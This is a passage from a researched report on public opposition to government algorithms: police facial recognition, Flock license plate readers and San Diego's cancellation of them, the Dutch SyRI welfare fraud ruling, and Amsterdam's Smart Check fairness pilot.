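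Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are more relevant to police searches. In 2018 NIST reported that the best software failed to find the right person in 0.2 percent of searches in a gallery of 12 million people, down from 4 percent in 2014. The best systems in its ongoing tests still have miss rates well below 1 percent on good photos. But in 2019 NIST found that, when comparing two photos, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. The gap varied widely between products, and was very small for some of the most accurate.

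Police and their supporters can fairly argue that the objection about errors has weakened since 2019. But the best results in NIST's tests come from clear, front-facing photos, and a thief on a shop camera may be looking down in bad light. Even a good algorithm can't help if the suspect isn't in the photo database or the officer ignores an alibi.

The number of known wrongful arrests has kept rising. MacMillan counted seven in May 2024, and six of those people were Black. The ACLU of Georgia now counts at least 14. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine as of March 2026 and found such errors "as much human as machine". An error rate can't be calculated from these counts, because nobody knows how many searches police run, and officers rarely mention them in their reports. In one case, a Tennessee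 grandmother spent six months in detention over bank thefts in North Dakota, and in September 2026 she sued for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

There is also some evidence that the technology reduces crime. *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (Johnson et al., 2024) compared 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and found that adopting facial recognition was associated with lower rates of violent felonies and homicide, but not with wider racial gaps in arrests for violent crime. But cities choose when to adopt it and may hire detectives or change tactics around the same time, so the study is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

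Many supporters of the bans would oppose police facial recognition even if it were perfectly accurate. EFF argues that the main harm is mass surveillance, because people can't leave their faces at home or replace them like a stolen ID. On this view, better software makes the problem worse, because police could use it to identify everyone at a protest and track them home, which an error-prone system would do poorly. Someone who worries mainly about wrongful arrests could accept Detroit's rules and hope for better software, but those rules do little to address fears of being tracked.

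### The European Union's limits

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder and armed robbery. The European Parliament had voted for a complete ban in 2023, but national governments insisted on exceptions.

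An EU country must pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must also approve each use in advance, although in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Police in London use live facial recognition, but they don't have to follow these rules because the UK is outside the EU.

The act also prohibits building face databases by indiscriminately copying photos from the internet, which is how Clearview AI built its gallery. It allows searches of recorded images, like the one that led police to Williams, under lighter rules. EU police can therefore run searches that San Francisco prohibits. Under the act, New Orleans' alerts would have needed a judge's approval and a much narrower watchlist.

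The act's ban on crime prediction is narrower. Police may not rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime, but they may use software to support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. LASER might have qualified for that exception, since most of its points came from arrests, gun incidents and parole, and officers decided what to do about the people on its list. PredPol would generally have fallen outside the ban because it ranked places rather than people.

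## License plate cameras and the Flock cancellations

By 2026, police in thousands of communities were using automated license plate readers every day. The campaign against the cameras has focused on Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017. Flock had about 120,000 cameras in 49 states by October 2026 and more than 4,800 police agencies as customers, according to Guardian figures cited in Bot Mutiny's *Flock Safety Job Cuts* (2026). More than 200 cities and counties have dropped the company since 2021, most of them in 2026.

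### How the cameras work

A Flock camera usually stands on a pole beside the road and photographs the back of each passing vehicle. The software records the plate, time and place, along with the vehicle's make, color, body type, and features such as a roof rack or bumper sticker. Flock says its cameras read 20 billion plates a month, according to TechSpot's *Flock is cutting more than a quarter of its workforce* (2026). That is an average of roughly 5,500 plates a day for each of its 120,000 cameras.

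The system alerts police when a new plate matches a "hot list" of stolen cars and vehicles linked to wanted or missing people. Police can also search old records. If a witness to a hit-and-run remembers only a red pickup with a ladder rack, heading north at about 9 p.m., a detective can search the nearby cameras for that description, get perhaps a dozen trucks, and then look up where else each one has been.

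Alerts would work even if the system deleted every plate that didn't match the list, but searches need stored records of every car because nobody knows in advance which one will matter. Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Someone who drives past the same camera on the way to and from work would have about 44 records stored under the old limit and ten under the new one, and ten are still enough to show when that person usually leaves home and comes back.

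### Why a local purchase became a national dispute

A police department that buys Flock cameras can keep its records to itself, share them with chosen agencies, or join a national network whose members can search one another's cameras. Joining is attractive because a stolen car may be two states away by the next morning. In return, officers from other member agencies can look up the town's residents. If 1,000 agencies with 30 users each joined such a network, 30,000 people could search the records of a town whose council had intended its 20 cameras only for local police.

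Michigan Public reported that many city officials learned only later how widely they had been sharing their data, and that federal agencies, including the Border Patrol, had searched it. Flock replied that each customer has "sole authority" over what it shares. Both accounts can be true, since a city can control a setting that no one there understands. But settings can also fail, as in San Diego, where an error by Flock let other California police agencies search the city's records after the system's launch, from December 29, 2023, to January 17, 2024, according to a San Diego Police Department presentation (2025).

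Sharing also let outside agencies use a city's records for purposes its voters opposed. The ACLU (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used local plate data for deportations, a Texas sheriff used it to look for a woman who had had an abortion, and a federal agency used plate readers to identify people at a gun show. These cases would alarm different groups of people, which helps explain why opposition to Flock has come from both parties. In Congress, the Republican Josh Hawley and the left-wing independent Bernie Sanders have introduced separate bills to restrict the cameras.

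Residents can complain to their council about how their own police use the cameras, but they have no vote over a sheriff in another state who searches the same data, and no practical way to monitor those searches. They can only influence whether their own city supplies the data, so many campaigns asked their cities to remove the cameras.

### From Austin to the August surge

Austin, Texas, ended its Flock contract in June 2025. Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Eugene, Oregon, were also among the early cities to leave. EFF counted at least 23 jurisdictions that ended, cancelled or rejected Flock programs in 2025. That count includes Denver, where the mayor kept the cameras on after the council rejected a contract extension.

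The next wave of cancellations followed a Super Bowl commercial about finding lost dogs, which Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, ran in February 2026. The ad was not about Flock, but *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Ring then cut its ties with the company, and that Flagstaff and Santa Clara were among the cities that suspended or ended their own contracts. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that Mountain View, California, voted unanimously to leave Flock the same month after discovering unauthorized access to its data. Common Dreams reported that 82 Flock contracts had ended between 2021 and the end of May 2026, 39 of them in 2026.

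In August, Secure Justice, the group that is suing San Francisco over police surveillance, counted 90 cities and counties that ended Flock contracts, about four times as many as in July. That brought its total since 2021 to 214, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The same month, the Washington Post published an investigation of officers who had misused plate readers. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) reports that hundreds of people protested outside Flock's annual conference in Atlanta and that campaigners planned 30 protests across Georgia that week. Each cancellation also gave campaigners elsewhere an example to show their own councils.

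Two Republican governors then joined the opposition. On August 28, Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. The Texas Tribune was about to report that a state agency had quietly used $30 million from a car insurance tax to pay for a network of them. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis said that where people drive was "none of the government's damn business". Days later, on August 31, the state's transportation department banned plate readers of every make from state highways.

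These orders came too late to explain most of August's cancellations, but they gave conservative officials elsewhere a reason to cancel too. El Paso and several smaller Texas cities and counties ended their contracts after Abbott's order, according to Smalley. Several Florida sheriffs gave up Flock cameras altogether, although the state had banned them only on its highways. Neither state stopped cities from paying for cameras on their own streets.

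The counts come from campaign groups and need some care. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* counts suspensions as well as terminations and dates each one by the vote or announcement, so a city's cameras may still have been running when it was added to the list. DeFlock, another campaign group, had counted only 23 contract endings, rejections and deactivations between July and mid-August, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). Either DeFlock used stricter criteria or most of the August decisions came in the last two weeks of the month.

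The largest recent count is 284 cancellations, from *ALPR Camera Contract Cancelations* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. Its entries run as late as October. It leaves out cities that only paused their cameras or changed vendors, but it covers plate readers in general, not just Flock's, so the difference from Secure Justice's 214 can't simply be attributed to two more months of cancellations. Even 284 is equivalent to only about 6 percent of Flock's police customers.

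Flock still cut 391 of its 1,409 jobs, or 28 percent, on December 2, 2026. Voluntary departures in October had already reduced the staff by 18 percent (Primack, 2026, *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*). Investors had valued the company at $8.4 billion in April.

ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) attributes the layoffs to slower growth than expected. Flock said that some of its problems were industry-wide and others its own, but it did not name police misuse as a reason for the layoffs. The cancellations probably contributed, since Flock lost customers and must have found it harder to attract new ones. The company is still growing, however, and plans to put more effort into drones, its fastest-growing product, and into tools against misuse of its plate readers.

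### San Diego's first fight over streetlight cameras

San Diego appears to be the largest US city to have shut off a fixed network of plate readers. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, recounts a similar earlier dispute in the city. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors. The Sustainability Department had proposed them to measure traffic and find free parking spaces. The police took more than a year to realize that some 3,000 streetlights now had cameras.

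Police began using the footage in 2018, including to investigate a deadly shooting at a restaurant. The cameras also recorded a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a man who was running away, and prosecutors later used the footage to convict the deputy. But residents had been told the cameras were for parking, and now they wanted to know who could use them to watch people. Civil rights, immigrant and privacy groups formed the TRUST SD Coalition, and the entire camera system was shut off in late summer 2020.

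The city then adopted its surveillance oversight ordinance, with a Privacy Advisory Board and yearly council reviews. OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (2025) reports that the council voted 6 to 3 in 2023 to approve plate readers. The new system cost about $2 million a year and had 500 streetlight cameras from Ubicquia, which hired Flock to read the plates. Because the cameras and plate readers came as a package, switching off only the plate readers would have saved no money.

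### How San Diego's council changed its mind

By the first annual review in late 2025, the San Diego Police Department had acknowledged sharing plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies. It stopped after guidance from the state's Department of Justice and issued a formal order against the practice in May 2025, according to its *Revised Annual Report* (2025). The department also had to resubmit its first report to the council because it had left out Flock's launch error.

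The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) advised the council to stop using the readers until the police fixed several problems. The most serious was that the city could not check who had seen its data. Flock stored the records on Amazon's servers, and the logs available to the police probably covered only San Diego's part of the system. The board found "no practical independent way" to rule out access by others, so it asked for a written assurance from Flock. It also noted that the outside security audit Flock supplied did not cover privacy, and that nobody at the city seemed to be reading such audits.

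A week later, a council committee voted unanimously to disregard the board's advice, ABC 10 News San Diego reported. On December 9 the full council heard more than 100 speakers and approved the readers 5 to 3. *Split City Council Votes to Keep Surveillance Camera Network* (Figueroa, 2025) reports both sides of the debate. Vivian Moreno feared misuse under the current federal administration. Henry Foster objected that the police captain who had managed the contract had retired and gone to work for Flock. Marni von Wilpert listed crimes the readers had helped solve and said she could not give them up over a "theoretical possibility" that the federal government might get the data.

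In October 2026 San Diego council member Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the license plate readers, announced that he wanted to end the Flock contract, which gave opponents a majority on the council (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*). On October 21 a council committee voted to end the city's use of Flock, but the full council still had to agree, and Mayor Todd Gloria could veto its decision (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*).

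News then broke that internal affairs investigators had used the readers to track a police officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. The department said it had used the system in six investigations of employees and that its policy allowed this. After the news, Von Wilpert and Raul Campillo withdrew their support, which gave opponents enough votes to override the mayor. Gloria announced that he would not veto the decision. On November 16 the council voted 7 to 0, with two members absent, to end the police's authority to use the readers, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). It also voted 5 to 2 to withdraw approval for the streetlight cameras themselves.

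The order of events suggests that the campaign and the scandal both helped change members' positions. Whitburn switched before the internal affairs case became a public issue, after months of local pressure and a national wave of cancellations. The case then changed the minds of two members whom more than 100 speakers had failed to persuade a year earlier. It was damaging partly because the police insisted that they had followed the rules. Von Wilpert had dismissed a risk as theoretical, but the city's own police department had since tracked a crime victim under a policy meant to prevent abuse.

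The annual review also mattered because without it, opponents would have had to find another way to get the question on the council's agenda, as opponents in Denver did. In San Diego the vote was already due in December, so the council president only had to move it forward by a few weeks.

By noon the next day, all officers except two administrators had lost access. Police could keep records they had already saved as evidence, while the city worked with Flock to delete the rest. Ubicquia agreed to remove the cameras at no charge, and they are due to be removed by February 1, 2027 (Ludy, 2026, *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras*).

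### Renewal votes and a contract dispute

Fort Wayne, Indiana, reached the same result with much less drama. Green (2026) reports in *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract* that the city's contract came up for renewal in the summer of 2026 and that, after weeks of study and public comment, the council voted 8 to 0 on August 25 to stop using the readers. Columbia, Missouri, also acted at renewal, though its 5 to 2 vote in November was closer. Both councils had to make a decision because their contracts were expiring.

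In Los Angeles, the police department itself declined to renew its Flock contract in July 2026, objecting to terms that gave the company ownership of the data its cameras collected there. The department's chief information officer said the terms had to make clear who owned the data and what happened to it. The announcement followed a critical audit by a city inspector general. That same month, the police commission voted to require public input and its own approval for any new plate-reader contract. Smalley reports that the department was still negotiating with Flock in September, so its refusal to renew was closer to a bargaining position than to a ban.

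### Mistaken flags, misuse and immigration searches

The Los Angeles audit provides the clearest figures on mistakes. According to Smalley's account, police investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen. That is a count, not an error rate, and its meaning depends partly on how many stolen cars the system identified correctly in the same period. As with face searches, even a low error rate produces many errors when software makes millions of comparisons. A false stolen-car alert can also be more dangerous than a false lead given to a detective, because officers may act on it within minutes and expect the driver to be a criminal. Police in San Francisco arrested Denise Green at gunpoint after her license plate was misread.

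Police can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct license plate reading. In Denver, they accused a woman of stealing a $25 package because Flock showed that she had driven nearby that day. GPS data later showed that she had passed through without stopping, according to Futurism.

Deliberate misuse has done the most political damage. Fortune reports that The Washington Post found more than 50 officers accused, charged or convicted of misusing plate readers, some to track former partners. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted one officer on 100 felony charges. An IT employee of the University of Georgia's police made 85 unauthorized searches, some about a hit-and-run involving his wife.

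Fifty officers are a tiny share of the people with access to these systems, but that count includes only those who got caught. Flock records which agency ran each search and the reason it gave, and in 2026 it began requiring a case code before officers can open stored data. The code makes a false reason easier to detect, but only if a supervisor compares it with the case file, and the results can be ambiguous. The sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, reviewed 758 searches and flagged 85 for a closer look, but some of those turned out to be ordinary police work on homicides and stolen cars.

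Immigration enforcement is a different problem because the officers involved may be following their own agency's rules. Federal agencies searched local data, and San Diego's police shared theirs, so fears about immigration enforcement had a factual basis. At a press conference before San Diego's 2025 vote, the head of the local labor council cited an Associated Press investigation that found the Border Patrol using plate data nationwide to look for suspicious travel patterns, Tamrat reported. It is much less clear how many people immigration officers have found through Flock in particular. Tighter settings reduce the risk, but they can't prevent an officer with legitimate access from running a search and passing on the result.

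A federal judge ruled in 2026 that a deputy's warrantless search of Flock records was unconstitutional, according to Bot Mutiny. If higher courts agreed, police could keep the cameras but would need a warrant for at least some searches, which would address much of the concern about misuse.

### Do the cameras solve or prevent crime?

Flock says its cameras helped close about a million investigations and find roughly 10,000 missing people in a year. San Diego's understaffed police made a similar case with individual examples. The cameras plausibly help in some cases, since a detective with a plate number and a list of sightings has much more to go on than one with a vague description.

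The company can say its plate readers "helped" solve a case that police would have solved anyway. Suppose a city's police would solve 20 of every 100 car thefts without the readers and 24 with them. If detectives check the readers every time, the company can count all 24 as successes, although the cameras made the difference in only four. San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board raised a simpler version of this objection. The police had reported that the readers assisted in 11 homicide cases without saying how many homicides the city had. The board said comparing benefits and risks was its hardest task because there was so little past data.

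Independent evidence is limited. In a randomized trial that Cynthia Lum and colleagues published in 2011, police in two neighboring Virginia jurisdictions patrolled crime hot spots with plate readers mounted on their cars. The readers had no detectable effect on crime. But the police had only a few readers, and the trial tested whether they deterred crime, not whether they helped detectives solve it, so its results are weak evidence about a permanent network of 500 cameras. The wave of cancellations has made a better test possible, which would compare the share of crimes solved in cities that dropped their cameras with the share in similar cities that kept them.

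In May 2026, eleven months after Austin dropped Flock, three suspects went on a shooting spree across the city. Mayor Kirk Watson, a Democrat, said that plate readers could have helped police find them more quickly. He may well be right, since the system is best at tracking a known car across a city. One case can't show whether the benefit justifies recording every driver, but councils that cancel will probably face this argument after the next serious crime.

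### Dropping Flock or dropping plate readers

A cancelled Flock contract doesn't always end plate reading. Walker, Michigan, is only changing vendors, and Boulder, Colorado, may do the same. But Tempe, Arizona, shut off all 33 of its readers in August 2026 and announced that it would not hire another company, according to Centers (2026), in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*.

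Changing vendors can satisfy people who object to Flock's contract terms or its national network, provided the new contract is better, but not those who object to police keeping a record of where everyone drives. A new supplier may also offer data sharing between agencies, so the same problem could recur. San Diego's decision offers more protection because the council withdrew permission for the technology as well as ending the deal with Flock. The police would need another council vote before they could use a competitor's plate readers.

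*Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that some police departments have had to unplug or remove cameras themselves after Flock ignored requests to take them down. In Lincoln Park, Michigan, the council had its cameras covered with black plastic bags while it considered what to do. Elsewhere, some opponents have sawed through poles or spray-painted lenses without waiting for a vote.

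Private cameras remain when a city cancels its police contract with Flock, and their owners can still give recordings to the police. Flock also sells to shops and homeowners' associations, and had nearly 1,000 business customers in October 2026.

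## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands

The Dutch national government ran SyRI, a system for detecting benefit fraud, under its own law, so opponents had no contract to target, whereas American cities could drop Flock by letting a contract run out. SyRI's opponents sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the rules that allowed it. In 2023 Amsterdam tried out Smart Check, which officials had designed to be fair and had opened to outside inspection. The city stopped it after it did badly in a live trial.

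### How SyRI worked

SyRI stands for Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication". It linked public bodies' existing records to find people who might be cheating on benefits, allowances or taxes. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes the procedure in detail.

Two or more bodies, such as a city and the tax office, asked the minister of social affairs for a project, usually in one neighborhood. Each sent its records to the Benefits Intelligence Agency, which replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes so it could match records about the same person without using the person's name. Software then compared the combined records with a risk model. If a person's records matched the model, the agency decoded them and passed them to analysts at the labor inspectorate, who removed the cases they considered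 false positives. The minister sent the remaining names to the participating bodies as "risk reports".

The government told the court that the model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer circumstances. Anyone whose total fell below a cut-off faced no further action. One indicator was low water use, because someone claiming a single person's benefit might be living with a partner elsewhere. Vervloesem (2020), in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*, pointed out that the person might instead be thrifty, collect rainwater or have a broken meter.

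SyRI only flagged people for officials to investigate, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme sent people debt notices. A risk report did not cut anyone's benefit, but it could stay in a register for two years, and police and prosecutors could request it.

The law listed 17 categories of data that SyRI could use, including work, fines, taxes, property, debts, education and benefits. The government kept secret the indicators, the points, the cut-off and the data it used in each project. Officials argued that cheats would otherwise change their behavior. Vervloesem doubted that anyone would leave a faucet open to fool the water company, and he was probably right. The officials' argument is stronger for other indicators. For example, a claimant who knew that SyRI compared the bank accounts known to the tax office with those known to the welfare office could move the money.

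The government did not tell people when SyRI processed their data or even when it flagged them. It published a notice in the official gazette before each project. Anyone could ask to see their entry in the register, but few people would think to ask unless they already suspected something.

### The Rotterdam neighborhoods and the lawsuit

On June 25, 2018, Rotterdam announced that data on all households in two neighborhoods, Bloemhof and Hillesluis, would go into SyRI. The notice, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Inzet SyRI in Bloemhof en Hillesluis* (2018), promised that the data would be destroyed within four weeks if nothing unusual turned up. It advised residents who were unsure whether their data were correct to contact the agency concerned, but did not specify which data the city would use.

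The opposition is easiest to trace through organizations, and it is unclear how many residents took part. Rotterdam BIJ1, a local political party, objected in *Suspected in Advance in Bloemhof en Hillesluis* that the city had announced 1,200 house searches, about one for every ten households. The party suspected ethnic profiling because Bloemhof and Hillesluis were among the most diverse neighborhoods in Rotterdam.

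A national coalition had already sued the government that March. It included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two privacy groups, an association of psychotherapy practices, a council representing benefit recipients, and two writers. The trade union federation FNV joined the case later that year. One of the privacy groups, Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, ran a media campaign called "Suspected from the outset". The group's freedom of information requests showed that officials had used SyRI mainly in low-income neighborhoods.

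Rotterdam's city council debated the project in July 2019, and a majority was willing to let it continue. Mayor Ahmed Aboutaleb stopped it anyway because he seriously doubted its legality, according to a letter that FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021) later sent the council. Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, attributes his decision to pressure from the lawsuit. That is plausible, since his doubts were about the law and a court was due to rule on it. His decision ended the use of SyRI in Bloemhof and Hillesluis seven months before the judgment.

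The United Nations expert on extreme poverty, Philip Alston, also wrote to the court. He called SyRI "the digital equivalent of fraud inspectors knocking on every door" in poor areas while leaving better-off areas alone. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that at the hearing in October 2019, the government admitted aiming SyRI at neighborhoods with more people on welfare, although it had no evidence of higher fraud rates there.

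### What the judges decided

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A government may interfere with these only if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society, for a purpose such as the country's economic well-being. The interference must also be proportionate, and the government may not use it if a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose.

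The government argued that fraud weakens the solidarity that keeps people willing to pay for social security. It put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not contest these figures. The judges agreed that fraud was a pressing problem and that the government should use new technology against it. They also rejected the claimants' argument that stricter checks on applications would make SyRI unnecessary.

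The government also did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked. Only two of the five projects planned under the SyRI law went ahead, according to Vervloesem, and a 2019 investigation by the newspaper De Volkskrant found that they had uncovered no new fraud.

The government lost because the law contained too few safeguards. Because the model was secret, people could not defend themselves against a risk report, and the judges could not check whether the indicators were sound. The judges saw a real risk that SyRI would associate fraud with low income or an immigrant background. The inspectorate's check for false positives did not reassure them, because the government had also not disclosed how analysts made the final selection.

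The judges also objected to the amount of data, finding it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that SyRI could not use. Each participating body decided for itself whether its own records were necessary, and no independent party reviewed the combined file before the ministry linked it. On February 5, 2020, The Hague District Court declared that the SyRI rules had no binding effect.

The judges did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, because they had no way to test for this. The claimants alleged that SyRI used deep learning, while the government called it a simple decision tree. The judges could not verify either account, but assumed that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time. They did not decide whether SyRI broke the EU's data protection law, and they held that using it only in "problem districts" was not necessarily disproportionate. Risk profiles as such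 remained lawful, as did a separate section of the act that let agencies share data to fight fraud.

The judges refused the claimants' requests to make the government publish its risk models and destroy all the data it had collected. They also ruled that the benefit recipients' council and the two writers could not bring claims in this case, so only the other organizations formally won.

### Why Amsterdam built Smart Check

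Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials hoped to improve a process in which a caseworker reviewed each welfare application and could refer it to investigators. Investigators could demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home unannounced, which could delay payment. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

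Smart Check would replace the caseworker's initial review. Officials wanted it to make fewer and more accurate referrals. They projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

They also had grounds to distrust the caseworkers' judgment. The city checked whom caseworkers had wrongly flagged, which governments rarely do before they adopt software, and found that women and Dutch nationals were disproportionately affected. Bias among human investigators had already done great damage elsewhere in the country. In a national scandal over childcare benefits, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the government resigned in 2021. The scandal involved an algorithm that produced risk profiles, but a participant in The Correspondent's *Can you expect algorithms to be unbiased?* pointed out that in one notorious part of it, an overzealous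 team of investigators had wrongly cut off many parents' payments without using an algorithm.

Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns how each characteristic, and sometimes each pair of characteristics, raises or lowers the risk. The model adds up these effects, so staff can see what contributed to a person's score. The final version used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. Applications with a risk score above 0.56 went to an investigator.

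The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, so if caseworkers had judged one group more harshly, the model could reproduce that bias. The cases were also unrepresentative. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

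### The welfare recipients' objections

The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. In the fall of 2021, city staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. Council members persuaded the staff to use fewer characteristics and to drop age, but after six months the council stopped cooperating. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

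The council considered an algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. At such a low rate, even a good model will flag many honest people, but so will caseworkers, so this is not a reason to prefer them. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association, a union for benefit recipients, raised objections more specific to software. He feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that errors would become harder to correct.

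Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. Later research suggests that recipients would indeed have been hard to persuade. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which promising a right to appeal raised trust in welfare AI only slightly among those affected. Their objections are not irrational, since a mistake would harm them most.

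Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, opposed the project on principle. He questioned whether a government may use data on past behavior to judge what its citizens will do. He also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

### Four ways to measure fairness

Staff first had to decide what a fair model would be. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results of the original model for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which differ depending on the question:

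| Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all applicants did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of all applicants did it wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Among applicants who did not need investigating, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Among applicants it flagged, what share did not need investigating? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse than Dutch applicants on every measure except the last, on which they did better. The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that the groups should bear that burden equally.

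No model that makes mistakes can satisfy every definition of fairness if the groups make serious errors at different rates. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 100 people in the first group and 200 in the second have made serious errors. A model catches 80 percent of the errors in both groups and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. In the first group, it flags 80 people correctly and 90 wrongly, so 53 percent of its flags are wrong. In the second, it flags 160 correctly and 80 wrongly, so 33 percent are wrong. Applicants without serious errors are equally likely to be flagged in both groups, but a flag is more likely to be wrong in the first group.

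### Reweighting the training data

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the original model on about 11 months of past applications. Experts then investigated the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. This was nearly the reverse of the caseworkers' bias.

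The analysts responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. In a hypothetical example, the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found errors in 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western ones. The usual method counts each Western case with an error as 1.25 cases and each non-Western one as 0.83, so each group has a weighted total of 50 errors. It adjusts the cases without errors in the opposite direction. Nationality then no longer predicts errors in the data, and the model is less likely to pick out characteristics associated with having a foreign passport.

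On the same past applications, the new model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. Internal tests suggested it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction covered only nationality. The model was still more likely to wrongly flag men, and the disadvantage for full-time parents grew. De Zwart had warned the city about such problems. A model that treats migrants fairly on average may still be unfair to migrant women, for example, or to those in certain parts of the city.

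### The live pilot

City council members learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, years into its development, and did not get to vote on it. The city had planned to start the pilot that month, but it ran from June to August, according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time the people it flagged could be investigated.

The model was supposed to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others.

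The model flagged too many applicants because serious errors were far more common in its training data than among ordinary applicants, which made a threshold of 0.56 too low. The city could have raised the threshold.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting corrects for a pattern in old cases, and if that pattern is weaker among new applicants, the correction goes too far. This may have happened with nationality, but it doesn't readily explain the result for women, because the analysts had not tried to correct the bias against men. The people who applied in the summer of 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants in ways that affected the scores.

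Chance may also have contributed to the difference. If 800 women and 800 men applied and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants, a 22 percent difference would mean 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap of at least 16 people would arise by chance about one time in five. The real number of wrongly flagged people may have been higher, which would make chance a less likely explanation.

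### Why the city gave up

De Koning admitted that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that political parties would have been right to criticize him. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

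The Participation Council did not directly cause this, since the city continued for 20 months after the council's letter. The pilot's results gave Groot Wassink his reason. The team was willing to treat those results as a problem to fix, but he was not, largely because he expected a political fight. The council's opposition and the memory of the childcare scandal probably made that fight look harder to win.

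The city went back to having caseworkers screen applicants, though its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told Pulitzer Center that this was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. Stopping Smart Check spared applicants a model that was no better than the caseworkers, but it didn't help people whom the caseworkers treat unfairly.

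### Secrecy and openness

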